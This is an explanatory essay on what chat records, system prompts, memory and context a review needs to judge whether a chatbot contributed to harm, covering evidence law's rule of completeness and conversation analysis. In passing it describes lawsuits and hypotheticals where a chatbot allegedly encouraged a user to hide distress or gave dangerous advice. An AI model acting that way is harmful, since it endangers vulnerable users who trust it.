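# What Record of an AI Conversation Is Needed to Judge Whether It Caused Harm

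## What a chat record contains and how it gets cut

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of text to produce text that fits what came before. People ask chatbots for help with homework and code, and many also confide in them. When a user dies, loses touch with reality or commits a crime after long conversations with a chatbot, relatives, journalists and courts look to the chat record for an explanation. An incident review is any inquiry by a court, regulator, company or researcher into whether an AI system contributed to harm.

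The public usually learns about a case of suspected harm from a few quoted messages, out of a conversation that may run to thousands. Reading the rest helps a great deal, but even the whole conversation does not show everything that shaped the replies, because it leaves out what happens between the user pressing "send" and the answer appearing.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chat model carries nothing over from one message to the next, although it appears to remember the conversation. For every reply, the product assembles one long text and feeds it to the model, which continues it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on Claude, calls this "stateless". The developer normally sends the entire conversation again with each new message. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the GPT models the same way.

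The assembled text usually starts with the system prompt, the instructions that the provider or developer gives the model and that the user seldom sees. It may also include memory, which is notes or passages from earlier conversations that the product feeds back to the model. Then come the earlier turns of the conversation (a turn is one message by the user or the chatbot) and, at the end, the new message. When a user types "What should I do tonight?", the screen shows that message and the forty turns before it, but the model may also receive several pages of company rules and a note that the user lost a job in spring.

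Anthropic publishes only some of the instructions it gives its models. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt, which Anthropic uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that Claude could recite rules on ending abusive conversations that were not in the published prompt. When he asked where the rules came from, Claude replied that further blocks on memory, search and tools follow the core prompt. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one fits Anthropic's acknowledgment that some versions are unpublished.

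These hidden instructions can change how a reader ought to judge a reply. In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published prompt dated 9 November, Anthropic instructs Claude to avoid asking "safety assessment questions" when it suspects a mental health crisis, and to voice its concern and offer resources instead. Someone who reads only the messages might think the model failed by not asking. The prompt lets a reader see that the company chose this behavior and debate whether it chose well.

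In long conversations, Anthropic may also append a reminder to the user's message, so the model can receive text under the user's name that the user did not type. Anthropic explains that developers who build on Claude can add system instructions in the middle of a conversation and write some of the chatbot's earlier turns themselves. A transcript from another company's app therefore does not prove, by itself, that the model wrote every line attributed to it. A conversation can also involve more than one model, because Claude users can switch models midway and safeguards on the more powerful Fable models redirect some queries to Opus 5. Anthropic put the average for these redirects at less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions.

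Memory is even harder to reconstruct. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It can also draw on custom instructions, which the user writes once to apply to all chats. A list of sources may appear under a reply, but OpenAI warns that it may omit some of the factors that shaped the reply. Even when memory is turned off, OpenAI keeps a limited use of such context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Memory can also change during a conversation. Claude has been able to update its memory entries this way since July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). An investigator who opens the memory settings months after a death may therefore find something quite different from what the model had at the time.

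The model can also lose access to older parts of a conversation. The context window is the text the model can take into account when it writes a reply, and it has a fixed maximum size. OpenAI measures it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and counts the reply and the model's intermediate reasoning toward the limit. For one 2024 version of its GPT-4o model, the limit was 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. Once a conversation outgrows the window, the product has to drop or condense some of the older turns. A message that appears in the transcript may therefore not have been in the window when the model wrote the disputed reply.

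### Excerpt, transcript, chat history, system record

People use "the chat logs" to mean several different things. An excerpt is part of a chat record shown without the rest, such as a screenshot or a quotation in a news story. A transcript contains all the visible messages from both sides of one conversation, in order. A chat history contains all the conversations a user had on one account, which matters when someone returns to the same subject in a new chat every night for months.

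The system record is what the provider stored about an exchange besides the visible messages, such as the model version, the memory and any safety flags. According to Anthropic, Claude's interface for developers returns the model's name with each reply and, when the model refuses a request, the category of policy that triggered the refusal. A family that has saved every message from a dead relative's phone can have the complete chat history and still have almost none of the system record, because that stays with the company.

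### Three questions for an incident review

"Did the chatbot cause this?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

*What did the user and the chatbot say?* A transcript settles this for one conversation, and a chat history settles it for the account.

Judging whether a reply was wrong requires knowing what information the system had. Suppose a user writes, "I'm finally going away for good," and the chatbot congratulates them. The reply is harmless if the user had spent the past hour planning a move to Portugal, but a grave failure if they had spoken of wanting to die. If they had said so a week earlier in a separate chat, the judgment depends on whether the system's memory carried that information into the new one. The messages alone may not show this, so the review also needs the system record. If memory did not carry the information over, the criticism may shift from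 the reply to the company's design of the product.

*Did the reply contribute to the harm?* A chatbot can give a terrible answer that the user ignores. Lawyers have long worked on what "contributed" means, and two of their ideas are also useful outside court.

The simpler one is but-for cause, under which conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This test can be hard to meet. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin along with several other drugs. The trial court told the jury that the heroin only had to be "a contributing cause", and the jury convicted the dealer, who received 20 years. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction for causing the death because the statute required but-for cause and the experts could not say that the man would have lived without the heroin.

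Civil courts in some American states, including California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, ask instead whether the conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would say contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The test usually includes the but-for test, since conduct does not count if the same harm would have occurred without it. The exception is when independent causes operate at the same time and each is sufficient on its own. If two separate fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, neither is a but-for cause, but both can be substantial factors.

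Other troubles in a person's life therefore do not automatically clear a chatbot company. In negligence cases, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant cannot escape responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor in causing the harm, so a user's depression and a chatbot's bad advice can both be substantial factors.

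The Judicial Council of California notes in its directions that the "conduct" the jury weighs is the culpable act or omission. This ties causation to whether the reply was wrong. The jury compares what happened with what would have happened if the chatbot had answered properly, which is a narrower question than whether the user would have been better off never using it. Nobody can rerun the conversation to find out, and the law requires only proof that causation is more likely than not. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the defendant wins. Gaps in the evidence therefore tend to hurt the plaintiff, while the company being sued holds the part of the record that is hardest to get.

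The timing of messages can also mislead. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a 12-year-old boy drowned in a lake, and the jury found the defendants negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death. The California Supreme Court rejected the jury instruction that used this phrase, partly because jurors could take "proximate" to mean nearest in time or place. Readers of a news story that quotes only the last night of a conversation could easily make the same mistake. Something the chatbot wrote in an ordinary week two months earlier may have mattered more than the messages closest to a death.

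### Four ways a record becomes incomplete

The most common way to cut a chat record is to select passages, which is often necessary because no newspaper can print thousands of messages. ChatGPT makes this easy by letting users create a link to a single reply without the rest of the conversation, as OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains. A stranger who opens a link to "You don't owe them an explanation" cannot tell whether the user was skipping a party or cutting off a family. Even if the user shares every message, people who open the link do not see the user's custom instructions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. OpenAI also leaves the list of memory sources out of shared links.

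Cutting off the start or end of a conversation leaves a passage that still reads smoothly, so readers may not notice the loss. If a user opens by asking the chatbot to play the villain in a story and the copy begins ten turns later, the villain's lines look like the chatbot's own advice. A missing end can hide a correction or the point where things got much worse. The end can also be lost by accident. A shared link from a personal ChatGPT account shows the conversation only as it stood when the user created or last updated the link.

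Splicing joins separate sessions into what looks like one conversation. The best-documented example is from 2022 and concerns a claim about consciousness rather than an injury. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, shared with colleagues and then published an "interview" with LaMDA, a conversational language model Google was developing. He believed the conversation supported taking LaMDA seriously as a person. Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* reports that Google put him on leave after he spoke out.

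The original version of *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) ends with a method section in which Lemoine explained to his colleagues how he had put the interview together. It combined nine conversations, four of his own from 28 March and five that a collaborator held on 30 March. The two shortened the material and sometimes changed the order of the exchanges. They also reworded some of their own prompts, and more than a dozen are labelled "[edited]". They did not reword LaMDA's replies, but where they had typed "continue" or "go on", they sometimes joined the replies into one. Lemoine could not say which model he had been talking to, because the interface hid it.

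Near the start of the interview, Lemoine tells LaMDA that he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks if that is true. LaMDA agrees and calls itself a person. That prompt is labeled "[edited]", so a reader cannot know what wording LaMDA was answering. Lemoine also observed that LaMDA's personas could differ from one conversation to the next, so the single character who seems to speak throughout the interview may be a product of the editing.

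Lemoine was more open about these changes than most people who publish excerpts. The document included links to the full conversations and gave the hours at which they should appear in Google's logs, so that colleagues could check. In the note that opens the published version, he told the public that he had merged several sessions and edited prompts, but he did not mention the changed order or the joined replies. The end of the text also seems to have been missing at one point. In a description preserved by the link-sharing site Upcarta, Lemoine called the interview incomplete because of a word limit in Gmail.

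Word counts replace the text of a conversation with numbers. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, used such counts in their lawsuit against OpenAI to compare how often the chatbot and their son had mentioned suicide. A count can cover a chat history too long to read aloud in court, and it can show how often a subject came up. But it doesn't distinguish a reply that urges a user to call a suicide hotline from one that encourages the user to die.

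## The rule of completeness in evidence law

Lawyers have dealt with selective quotation for centuries. Under the rule of completeness, when one party presents a misleading part of a statement, the other party may add the part that corrects it. In the standard example, a murder defendant tells the police that he owned the gun but sold it months before the killing. If the jury hears only that he owned it, they get a false idea of what he said, even though the quotation is accurate.

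Judges developed the rule for letters, confessions and conversations, most of them far shorter than a chat history. Parts of the rule fit a chatbot case well, but others raise questions that no court seems to have answered.

### How the rule developed

American courts inherited two versions of the rule from England, as Bouck explains in *Two Rules of Completeness* (2025). In the Queen's Case of 1820, English judges held that if one side used part of what a party had said in a conversation, that party could introduce everything else he said in it about the subject of the suit. In *Prince v. Samo* (1838), the court admitted only what would qualify or explain the words already in evidence. American courts have mostly preferred this narrower version, though Bouck finds that in practice they often do not clearly distinguish the two versions.

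John Henry Wigmore, who wrote an influential treatise on American evidence law, also favored the narrower version. He wrote that the opponent may put in the remainder to give the court "a complete understanding of the total tenor and effect of the utterance". He admitted that it is hard to say what the whole of an utterance is. He meant the whole thought rather than the whole page or paragraph, and a complicated thought takes more words than a simple one. The whole is even harder to identify in a chat log, because a user can spend forty turns on one worry or raise five subjects in a single message.

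At common law, when one party introduced only part of a statement, the opponent usually had to wait until cross-examination or their own case to introduce the rest. Federal Rule of Evidence 106, adopted in 1975, let the opponent interrupt and demand the missing part at once. In *Evidentiary Irony and the Incomplete Rule of Completeness*, the law professors Capra and Richter (2020) trace how the rule was drafted. The drafters thought that "repair work" later in the trial might come too late. They abandoned an early draft that would have admitted any relevant remainder and chose a fairness test from the rule on depositions. The Department of Justice called "fairness" vague and asked them to limit the rule to the same document and the same subject, but they refused.

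The drafters also left two gaps in Rule 106. The rule covered only writings and recorded statements, because they thought it would take too long to establish what people had said in an unrecorded conversation. And it had no provision for cases where the missing part was hearsay.

### *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey*

The U.S. Supreme Court's main decision on completeness, *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988), concerned a letter. A Navy pilot and her student died when their training plane crashed. Her husband, Rainey, also a Navy pilot, sued the manufacturer and argued that the engine had lost power. About six months after the crash, he had written to the Navy's investigator, disputing the theory that the pilots had stalled the plane in a sharp turn and explaining at length why he believed the engine had lost power. The letter also conceded that his wife had tried to cancel the flight, partly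 because her student was tired, and that one of the two had turned hard right when another aircraft came into view.

At trial, the defense lawyers called Rainey as a witness and asked him only about the facts that hurt his case. When his own lawyer tried to ask whether the same letter named a loss of power as the most probable cause, the judge stopped him because the question called for an opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the judge had clearly abused his discretion. Without Rainey's answer, jurors could have concluded that he did not believe the power-loss explanation and had come up with it later for the lawsuit.

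The defense had quoted accurately, so the harm lay in that inference. An accurate excerpt from a chat log can mislead in the same way. Suppose a company's lawyer reads out a user's message, "I've felt like this since I was twelve," and leaves out the next one, "but it was never this bad before this year." The jury would take the first message to mean that nothing had changed.

The justices relied on relevance instead of applying Rule 106. They reasoned that if only a second passage can prevent a misunderstanding of the first, the second is relevant, and relevant evidence is generally admissible. They also described Rule 106 as a partial codification of the common law. Lawyers therefore had to look to several sources of law for the right to complete a statement, and courts disagreed about that right.

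### The conflicts between courts

The worst conflict concerned hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, but a party may use an opponent's own statements against the opponent. The opponent cannot rely on the same rule to offer the rest of what they said. A prosecutor could therefore play half of a defendant's recorded phone call and object to the other half as hearsay.

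Capra and Richter give the example of *United States v. Adams* (2013), in which a state judge was accused of conspiring to buy votes. In a recorded call, a witness told him that a grand jury had asked whether he had appointed her as an election officer. He laughed, repeated the question, and said he had no real authority to appoint anybody. Prosecutors cut the statement about his authority, and what remained sounded like an admission. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit agreed that the cut was unfair, but held that its own precedents gave him no remedy.

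Other appeals courts had ruled the opposite way. In *United States v. Sutton* (1986), the D.C. Circuit held that the fairness test could not serve its purpose if a hearsay objection defeated it. Some opinions took a middle position and suggested that the missing part could be admitted only as context, not as proof.

Courts also disagreed about unrecorded speech. Most appeals courts allowed a party to complete it, relying on the common law or on a general rule about how judges run trials, but the Ninth Circuit refused. The Fifth Circuit did both in 2017, in two different cases.

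The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules spent four years on these conflicts. Its 2021 report, which the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2025) reprints, recommended settling both in favor of completion. Questions of completeness tend to come up mid-trial, and the committee wanted lawyers and judges to find the answer in one rule. The resulting amendment took effect on 1 December 2023.

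### The federal rule, step by step

The current text, in Counsel Stack's *Rule 106*, applies when a party introduces "all or part of a statement". It therefore covers a message quoted in full, which can still mislead if its meaning depends on another message. It does not cover a newspaper article or the complaint that opens a lawsuit, because publishing or filing one does not introduce evidence. OpenAI objects that the Raine family's complaint quotes their son's chats selectively, but the rule does not apply to that objection until someone offers the chats in evidence.

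Only an adverse party may invoke the rule. In a suit over a user's death, the family and the company can each use it against the other. Journalists and other users cannot invoke it.

The adverse party may then require more of the same statement, or a different statement, if it "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". Federal courts have read this rule narrowly. The first passage must give a false impression of what the speaker said, and the second must correct it. In *United States v. Haddad* (1993), a man told police that the marijuana in his apartment was his but that he knew nothing about the gun near it. Prosecutors used the first half to suggest that he must have known about the gun, and the appeals court held that the jury should have heard the rest. In *United States v. Williams* (2019), a man first denied knowing about a gun in his rental car and later confessed that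 it was his. The appeals court held that the trial court did not have to admit the denial, because it did not change the meaning of the confession.

The adverse party can insist on the addition "at that time", without waiting for their own turn. Judges may also allow it later. The official committee note, reprinted in Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello's *Evidence* (2023), preserves that discretion.

Since 2023, a hearsay objection no longer blocks the addition. Whether the jury may treat the added words as true depends on why they matter. The murder defendant's claim that he sold the gun corrects the false impression only if it is true, so the jury may consider it as proof of the sale. If the dispute is about what someone heard before acting, the added words are relevant whether or not what they say is true. A chatbot's replies will often matter for this second reason. A reply telling a user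 that his neighbors were spying on him is evidence of what he read before he confronted them, not evidence that they were spying.

The other change in 2023 extended the rule to statements in any form, including unrecorded speech. This could matter when a user talks to a chatbot aloud and no one keeps the audio. The party who wants to add a statement must still bring admissible evidence that someone made it, perhaps from a friend who was in the room. A judge can also exclude the statement if the difficulty of proving it substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

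The amendment removed only the hearsay objection. Privilege, such as the protection for conversations with a lawyer, can still keep the missing part out. One appeals court sensibly suggested in *United States v. LeFevour* (1986) that if the missing part cannot be admitted, the misleading excerpt must be excluded too.

### California's section 356

The Raine family sued in state court in San Francisco, where California's Evidence Code applies. The code's rule of completeness, in Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 356*, is written in a much older style than the federal rule. It closely follows the wording of New York's Field Code of 1850, which Counsel Stack's *United States v. Bailey* quotes.

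| | Federal Rule 106 | California section 356 |
|---|---|---|
| What one party has introduced | All or part of a statement | Part of an act, declaration, conversation or writing; a letter; or a detached item of any of these kinds |
| What the other party may add | Any other part or any other statement | The whole on the same subject; the answer to a letter; whatever makes a detached item understandable |
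| Test | Fairness | Same subject, or necessary for understanding |
| Timing | At once, though a judge may allow it later | Not stated |
| Hearsay | No bar | Not stated, but courts have let it in |

California courts admitted hearsay to complete a statement even before the state enacted the section in 1965. In *Rosenberg v. Wittenborn* (1960), a driver told a police officer after an accident that he had entered the intersection on a red light at about 30 miles per hour and that his brakes had failed. The injured plaintiffs put the first part of his statement into evidence, and the appeals court held that fair play required the jury to hear about the brakes too.

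The California Supreme Court later went further in *People v. Vines* (2011). A robbery defendant wanted to quote the part of an accomplice's police statement that implicated a third man. The court held that if he did, prosecutors could add the part in which the accomplice named the defendant as the shooter, even though defendants normally have a constitutional right to cross-examine people who make such accusations.

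Section 356 has some advantages for chat logs. It names conversations and writings, so nobody has to argue about whether a chat is a "statement". It also pairs a letter with its answer, much like a chatbot exchange, so if one side reads out the user's message, the other may read out the reply. The section does not mention the reverse case, where someone quotes only the reply, but the user's message would usually be necessary to understand it.

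The phrase "the whole on the same subject" could let in much more than the federal test does, depending on how the judge describes the subject. If the subject is whether a user should tell his mother about his depression, the whole might be twenty messages, but if the subject is his mental health, the whole might be half the chat history. A company that wants to show months of supportive replies will ask for the broad description, and a family that wants to keep private conversations out of court may prefer the narrow one.

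### Applying the rule to a chat log

No ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply the rule of completeness to a chatbot log. Court decisions about chats have mainly concerned whether the opposing side may see or use them at all. In February 2026 a federal court in New York held that prosecutors could use a fraud defendant's AI chats about his defense strategy (CCSB, *Chat with Caution*, 2026). In March a Delaware court relied on a chief executive's ChatGPT records in a dispute over a $500 million acquisition (Alston & Bird, *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You*, 2026). In June a Texas judge, after reading a party's ChatGPT conversations in private, ruled that chats prepared for a lawsuit can be protected (Foley & Lardner, *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026). As more chats reach trial, parties will probably argue about missing passages.

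A user's messages to a chatbot are clearly statements, but the chatbot's replies may not be. The federal hearsay rules define a statement as something a person asserts, and a language model is not a person, so a lawyer could argue that Rule 106 does not cover the replies.

This argument looks weak. The definition applies only to the hearsay rules, which do not include Rule 106. Before 2023, Rule 106 expressly covered "a writing", which includes a chat log, and the committee shortened the text to broaden the rule. Even if a judge accepted the argument, a reply that corrects a misunderstanding would still be relevant under the reasoning in *Beech Aircraft*.

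Cheng and Bowerman (2021) argue in *Completing the Quantum of Evidence* that, under the rule, a party must offer the whole "quantum" of evidence or none of it. On this view, it matters less whether a machine can make statements, but someone would still have to decide whether the quantum is one reply, one transcript or the whole chat history.

The federal text sets no time limit on "any other statement", so it does not exclude a conversation just because it took place months earlier. State rules can be stricter. In Massachusetts, the addition must come from the same writing or conversation, according to *Guide to Evidence Section 106. Doctrine of completeness* (2025). Maine's highest court has refused to let a party complete a statement with separate statements made before or after it.

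Some of the cases Bouck collects resemble the problem of separate chats. In *Jackson v. State* (2017), Georgia's supreme court held that two phone calls from prison were separate conversations because they covered different topics and unrelated calls came between them. By that reasoning, a March chat about a breakup and a June chat about a job would be two conversations, even though they are in the same account.

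This changes when one conversation refers to another. The law professor Dale Nance, whose articles from the 1990s still offer the fullest theory of the rule, noted that common-law courts routinely made an exception when a statement referred to an earlier one, even implicitly. If a user writes, "I'm going to do what we talked about in March," the March conversation is the obvious completion. The system's memory can create a similar link without the user typing any reference, and the lawyers may need the system record to find it. An old conversation with no such link will probably fail the federal fairness test, but a party may still offer it as ordinary evidence if it is relevant and no other rule excludes it.

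**What if the user has died?** The right to complete a statement belongs to the opposing party, not the speaker, so the speaker's death does not end it. Death makes the right more important, because a dead user cannot testify to the rest of the conversation. Some courts that excluded completing statements suggested that the defendant could testify to the rest instead. Capra and Richter call this a poor remedy even for a living defendant, because the jury may already have made up its mind and will distrust a late explanation.

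A December 2024 change to federal hearsay law also made the rule more useful to families. If a claim derives from a dead person's own rights, as when an estate sues for what that person suffered, the other side can now use against the estate any statements it could have used against the person. A company could quote a user's message, "You're the only one who helps," against his estate, but the estate could not use the same provision to offer his other messages. Rule 106 would let the estate add the message he sent a minute later if the quotation was misleading without it.

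### The worry about self-serving material

The hearsay rule stops people from putting their own self-serving statements before a jury without facing cross-examination. Wigmore feared that parties would use the completeness rule to get around this restriction. In 2000, the Ninth Circuit gave the same reason for excluding the favorable parts of a defendant's confession.

Nance argued that the rule would be nearly pointless if it could not overcome such objections. A party can already introduce relevant and admissible evidence when its turn comes, so a separate right to complete makes sense only if it lets in evidence that would otherwise be excluded. This argument is strong for the older common-law right but weaker for Rule 106, which also gives a party the right to interrupt. Nance gave a reason to value the right to interrupt too, which is that jurors should not have to connect two halves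 of a statement that they hear days apart.

Capra and Richter also argued that, in fairness, a party that uses an excerpt to mislead gives up the right to object to the correction. The committee adopted this argument. The two professors doubted that the change would flood trials with self-serving statements, because the fairness test lets in only what corrects a false impression. Both advised the committee, so its agreement is not independent support for their view, but *Williams* is a good example of the test keeping out a self-serving denial.

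Chatbot companies will have plenty of favorable material to offer. Suppose a family introduces a reply in which the chatbot encouraged a user to hide his distress from his parents, and the company wants to add fifty earlier replies that recommended a crisis line. If the family's lawyer told the jury that the chatbot never mentioned outside help, the company has a good case for adding some of them. If the lawyer only quoted the reply, the narrow test should not admit the earlier ones under the completeness rule, because they do not change what the quoted reply meant. The company could still offer them in its own case to show how the product usually behaved.

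Bouck would prefer a broader test that gives judges more room to admit context. *United States v. Williston* (2017) shows both the appeal and a drawback of that approach. Prosecutors played parts of a videotaped police interview to show that a murder suspect's expressions were unnatural and remorseless. The trial judge excluded other parts in which the suspect cried, which anyone judging his expressions would surely want to see, and the appeals court upheld the decision. The judge had offered to play the whole video, but the defense declined because it contained other damaging statements. A family could face the same choice with a chat history full of secrets.

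### Where the rule stops

Rule 106 can leave most of a chat history unseen even when a court applies it perfectly. According to the committee note, the amendment does not give a "green light" to everything a party has cut. The test is whether an excerpt misrepresents a statement, and people reviewing an incident have to consider more than that. Suppose a user has died, and a lawyer accurately quotes a harmful reply together with the message it answered. Two thousand ordinary messages from the weeks before may show whether the user was getting worse, which bears on whether the reply contributed to his death. The rule gives no right to add those messages because they do not correct anything about the reply.

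The rule also does not require parties to preserve the missing part or hand it over. Those duties come from other areas of law, such as the legal hold, which requires a party to stop deleting records that a case may need. According to the committee note, if a party cannot prove that an unrecorded statement existed, nothing shows that the excerpt is misleading, and the judge should refuse the request. The same reasoning could apply to a deleted chat. If a family remembers a crucial message but has no copy, witness or other proof of it, the jury may see only the company's excerpt.

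## How the meaning of a message depends on the messages around it

To apply the rule of completeness, a judge has to decide whether a missing passage would change the meaning of a quoted one. The rule includes no method for deciding this, and the best place to look for one is conversation analysis, a field that grew out of sociology and studies recordings of everyday talk in detail. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed it from the 1960s on. As Goodwin and Heritage recount in *Conversation Analysis* (1990), leading linguists then thought real speech too messy to study and worked with made-up sentences. Sacks and his colleagues recorded real conversations and found them orderly, even in their interruptions and pauses.

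### Turns and pairs

People in conversation almost always talk one at a time, although nobody fixes the order or length of the turns in advance. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson tried to explain this in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974). A turn consists of units, such as sentences, whose endings listeners can predict. When a unit ends, the turn can pass to someone else. If the speaker has chosen someone, for example by asking them a question, that person should speak next. Otherwise anyone may start, and if nobody does, the speaker may continue. Anyone who might want to speak therefore has to work out what the current speaker is doing.

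A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for an acceptance or a refusal. Schegloff and Sacks, in *Opening up Closings* (1973), call these adjacency pairs. The two turns come from different speakers, one right after the other, and the first limits what the second can properly be. This limit is a social norm, so it still matters when people break it. If someone doesn't return a greeting, the other person notices and draws conclusions from it.

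A message's place in a conversation can also determine what kind of message it is. Schegloff and Sacks point out that nothing in the wording of a sentence makes it an answer. "It's raining" is a remark about the weather, unless someone has just asked "Are you going for a run?", in which case it probably means no. Quoting a chatbot's reply without the user's question removes what made the reply an answer.

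In a 1984 passage that Marjorie Harness Goodwin quotes in *Shifting Frame*, the sociologist John Heritage calls every action in a conversation "context-shaped", because nobody can properly understand it without what came before, especially immediately before. Goodwin and Heritage also call each action "context renewing", because it becomes part of the context for the next one. Suppose a user mentions an odd pattern in some numbers and the chatbot calls it "your discovery". Both may then write about "the discovery" as if it were an established fact. An excerpt that begins ten turns later would not show who introduced the word.

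The next turn is also evidence of how the listener understood the last one. If B answers, B has taken A's turn as a question, and if B apologizes, B has taken it as a complaint. Sacks and colleagues call this a "proof procedure" and note that students of literary texts have nothing like it. An analyst can check an interpretation against the reaction of the person the words were meant for. The first speaker can also check, and can correct a misunderstanding in the following turn, which conversation analysts call repair.

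People also interpret a turn as a response to the one just before it, unless the speaker signals otherwise. This helps explain why cuts in a chat log are hard to notice. If someone deletes six messages, readers will take the next reply as an answer to the message now above it.

### "Yes, do it tonight"

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Yes, do it tonight." A reader who sees only this message knows that the chatbot encouraged someone to act that night. The "yes" suggests that the chatbot was replying to something, but the message doesn't show whether "it" meant getting a haircut, killing someone, or something else. A reader who already knows that the user came to harm will be tempted to assume that "it" referred to that harm.

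The reply reads differently once the reader sees the message before it, in which the user asked, "Should I do it tonight or wait until the weekend?" The chatbot was choosing between two times she had suggested, so the reply no longer looks like an unprompted order. But the chatbot didn't question whether she should do it at all, and the reader still doesn't know what "it" is.

Forty turns earlier, the user had written, "I have to tell Mark I'm moving out. He scares me when he's been drinking, and that's most evenings." So "it" appears to be a conversation with a partner, and a reader who feared a suicide or a crime can set that fear aside. But the message also raises a new worry, because tonight may be the worst time to tell him. If the chatbot made a mistake, it was about the timing, not about supporting her decision to leave.

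A careful reviewer would also read the turns in between. The user might have said that Mark was away until Friday and that she would phone him, in which case tonight could be the safest choice. Or the conversation might have moved on to packing a bag, so that "it" now meant the packing. The reviewer would also want the system record, to check whether the message about Mark's drinking was still in the context window when the model wrote its reply.

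The user then writes, "OK. He gets back from the pub at eleven, I'll tell him then." Her reply shows that she plans to act on the advice by telling Mark face to face that night, after he has been drinking. If she had written, "Good, I'll call him from my sister's," the same four words from the chatbot would have been much less dangerous.

Her message also gives the chatbot a chance to clear up any misunderstanding. Answering "Wait, please don't do this while he's drunk" would correct the advice, while "You've got this!" would make things worse. The record used to judge a disputed reply should therefore include at least the user's reaction and the chatbot's response to it.

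Even then, the transcript shows only what the user understood and planned, not whether she went through with it or would have told Mark that night anyway. Conversation analysts would also object that the example is invented. Goodwin and Heritage warn that invented material shows a narrower range of behavior than real conversation, and real users often reply with just "ok" or change the subject. Experiments are needed to measure how often added context changes readers' judgments.

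### One videotape, two trials

People can still disagree when they have more context, as the trials over the beating of Rodney King showed. In March 1991, a man filmed Los Angeles police officers beating King, a Black motorist they had stopped for a traffic violation. Many people who saw the tape on television assumed a conviction was almost certain. But in 1992 a jury convicted none of the four officers on trial, even though the tape was the main evidence against them.

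*Professional Vision* (Goodwin, 1994) examines how the defense lawyers achieved this. The prosecution treated the tape as self-explanatory, while the defense made it their main exhibit and taught the jury how to watch it. One lawyer had individual frames enlarged, cropped and pasted side by side on a display more than a meter long. He then laid clear sheets over the photographs, with thick white lines outlining King's body. The outlines drew attention away from the officers, and the jurors could study each position of King's body for as long as they liked, without the speed and confusion of the tape.

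The defense also gave the jury a coding scheme, a set of categories for sorting what one sees. Police are trained to escalate force when a suspect is aggressive and reduce it when he cooperates. An expert applied this to the tape and divided the beating into ten separate uses of force, each with its own "assessment period". Under this scheme, another blow marked the end of a period of de-escalation. King was lying face down, but a police sergeant testified that he was starting to be aggressive because his leg was bending and his buttocks had begun to rise. The sergeant also said it did not concern him that an officer had stepped on King's neck.

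At the first trial, the prosecutors disputed particular movements but not the categories. At a federal trial a year later, other prosecutors interpreted the same tape differently. They argued that King's leg jerked because someone had just hit it with a metal club, and they pointed to officers who stood around watching. That jury convicted two of the four officers.

Goodwin presents the new interpretation as a key difference between the trials, but his study cannot show that it decided the outcome. The second jury considered different charges and heard King testify. Goodwin also had only partial access to the trials and attended only the prosecution's closing arguments at the second one. Still, his study is good evidence that both sides can have the complete record and disagree about what happened.

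Lawyers can treat a chat history in much the same way. They can enlarge six messages on a board, or sort thousands of replies into categories. Suppose a company counts every reply that contains a hotline number as a "crisis referral". A reply that gives the number and then goes along with the user's plan would count in the company's favor. The other side would need to see both the definition and the messages to re-sort the messages by its own rules.

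The sergeant could testify about what police officers perceive, but when the prosecutor asked what King perceived, he replied, "I've never been a suspect." Goodwin notes that being a victim is not a profession, so no expert could speak for King in the same way. A chatbot company can call engineers to explain its model's replies, but a user's family may have nobody who can explain with equal authority what those replies meant to the user.

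### How police interviews change on paper

Researchers who compare recordings of police interviews with the written versions have found that the written versions often leave out the questions. In the Netherlands, officers usually type up a suspect's statement during the interrogation, sometimes as a first-person story. *Institutional and Academic Transcripts of Police Interrogations* (Komter, 2022) draws on 34 recorded interrogations and the police reports of them.

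In one case, a woman suspected of stealing from a market stall admitted biting the stallholder. In the written statement, she explains that she did it because the stallholder was pulling at her, and in the next sentence she says that she has not told the whole truth but will do so now. On the recording, the two sentences are separated by half an hour of talk, during which the officer steered her toward a confession. He also supplied the words about telling the truth, read them out as he typed and asked if they were okay. She whispered, "Okay." Komter found that judges treat such statements as the suspect's own words and hold suspects to them.

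In England and Wales, the police make audio recordings of interviews with suspects, but the courts rely mostly on a written version. In *Tapes, transcripts and trials* (2018), Haworth, a linguist and former barrister, compared the two. Officers asked one man what he had been going to do with a knife. He was silent for almost three seconds and then replied, "Sweet sod all actually." The official record leaves out the silence, and without it he comes across as much more confrontational than he does on the recording.

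The official record also covers only seven minutes of his fifteen-minute interview. It omits his question about why the police came back after he told them to leave him alone. Instead it contains a statement that they came because of his ex-wife's call and their "subsequent concern for him", which nobody had mentioned in that exchange.

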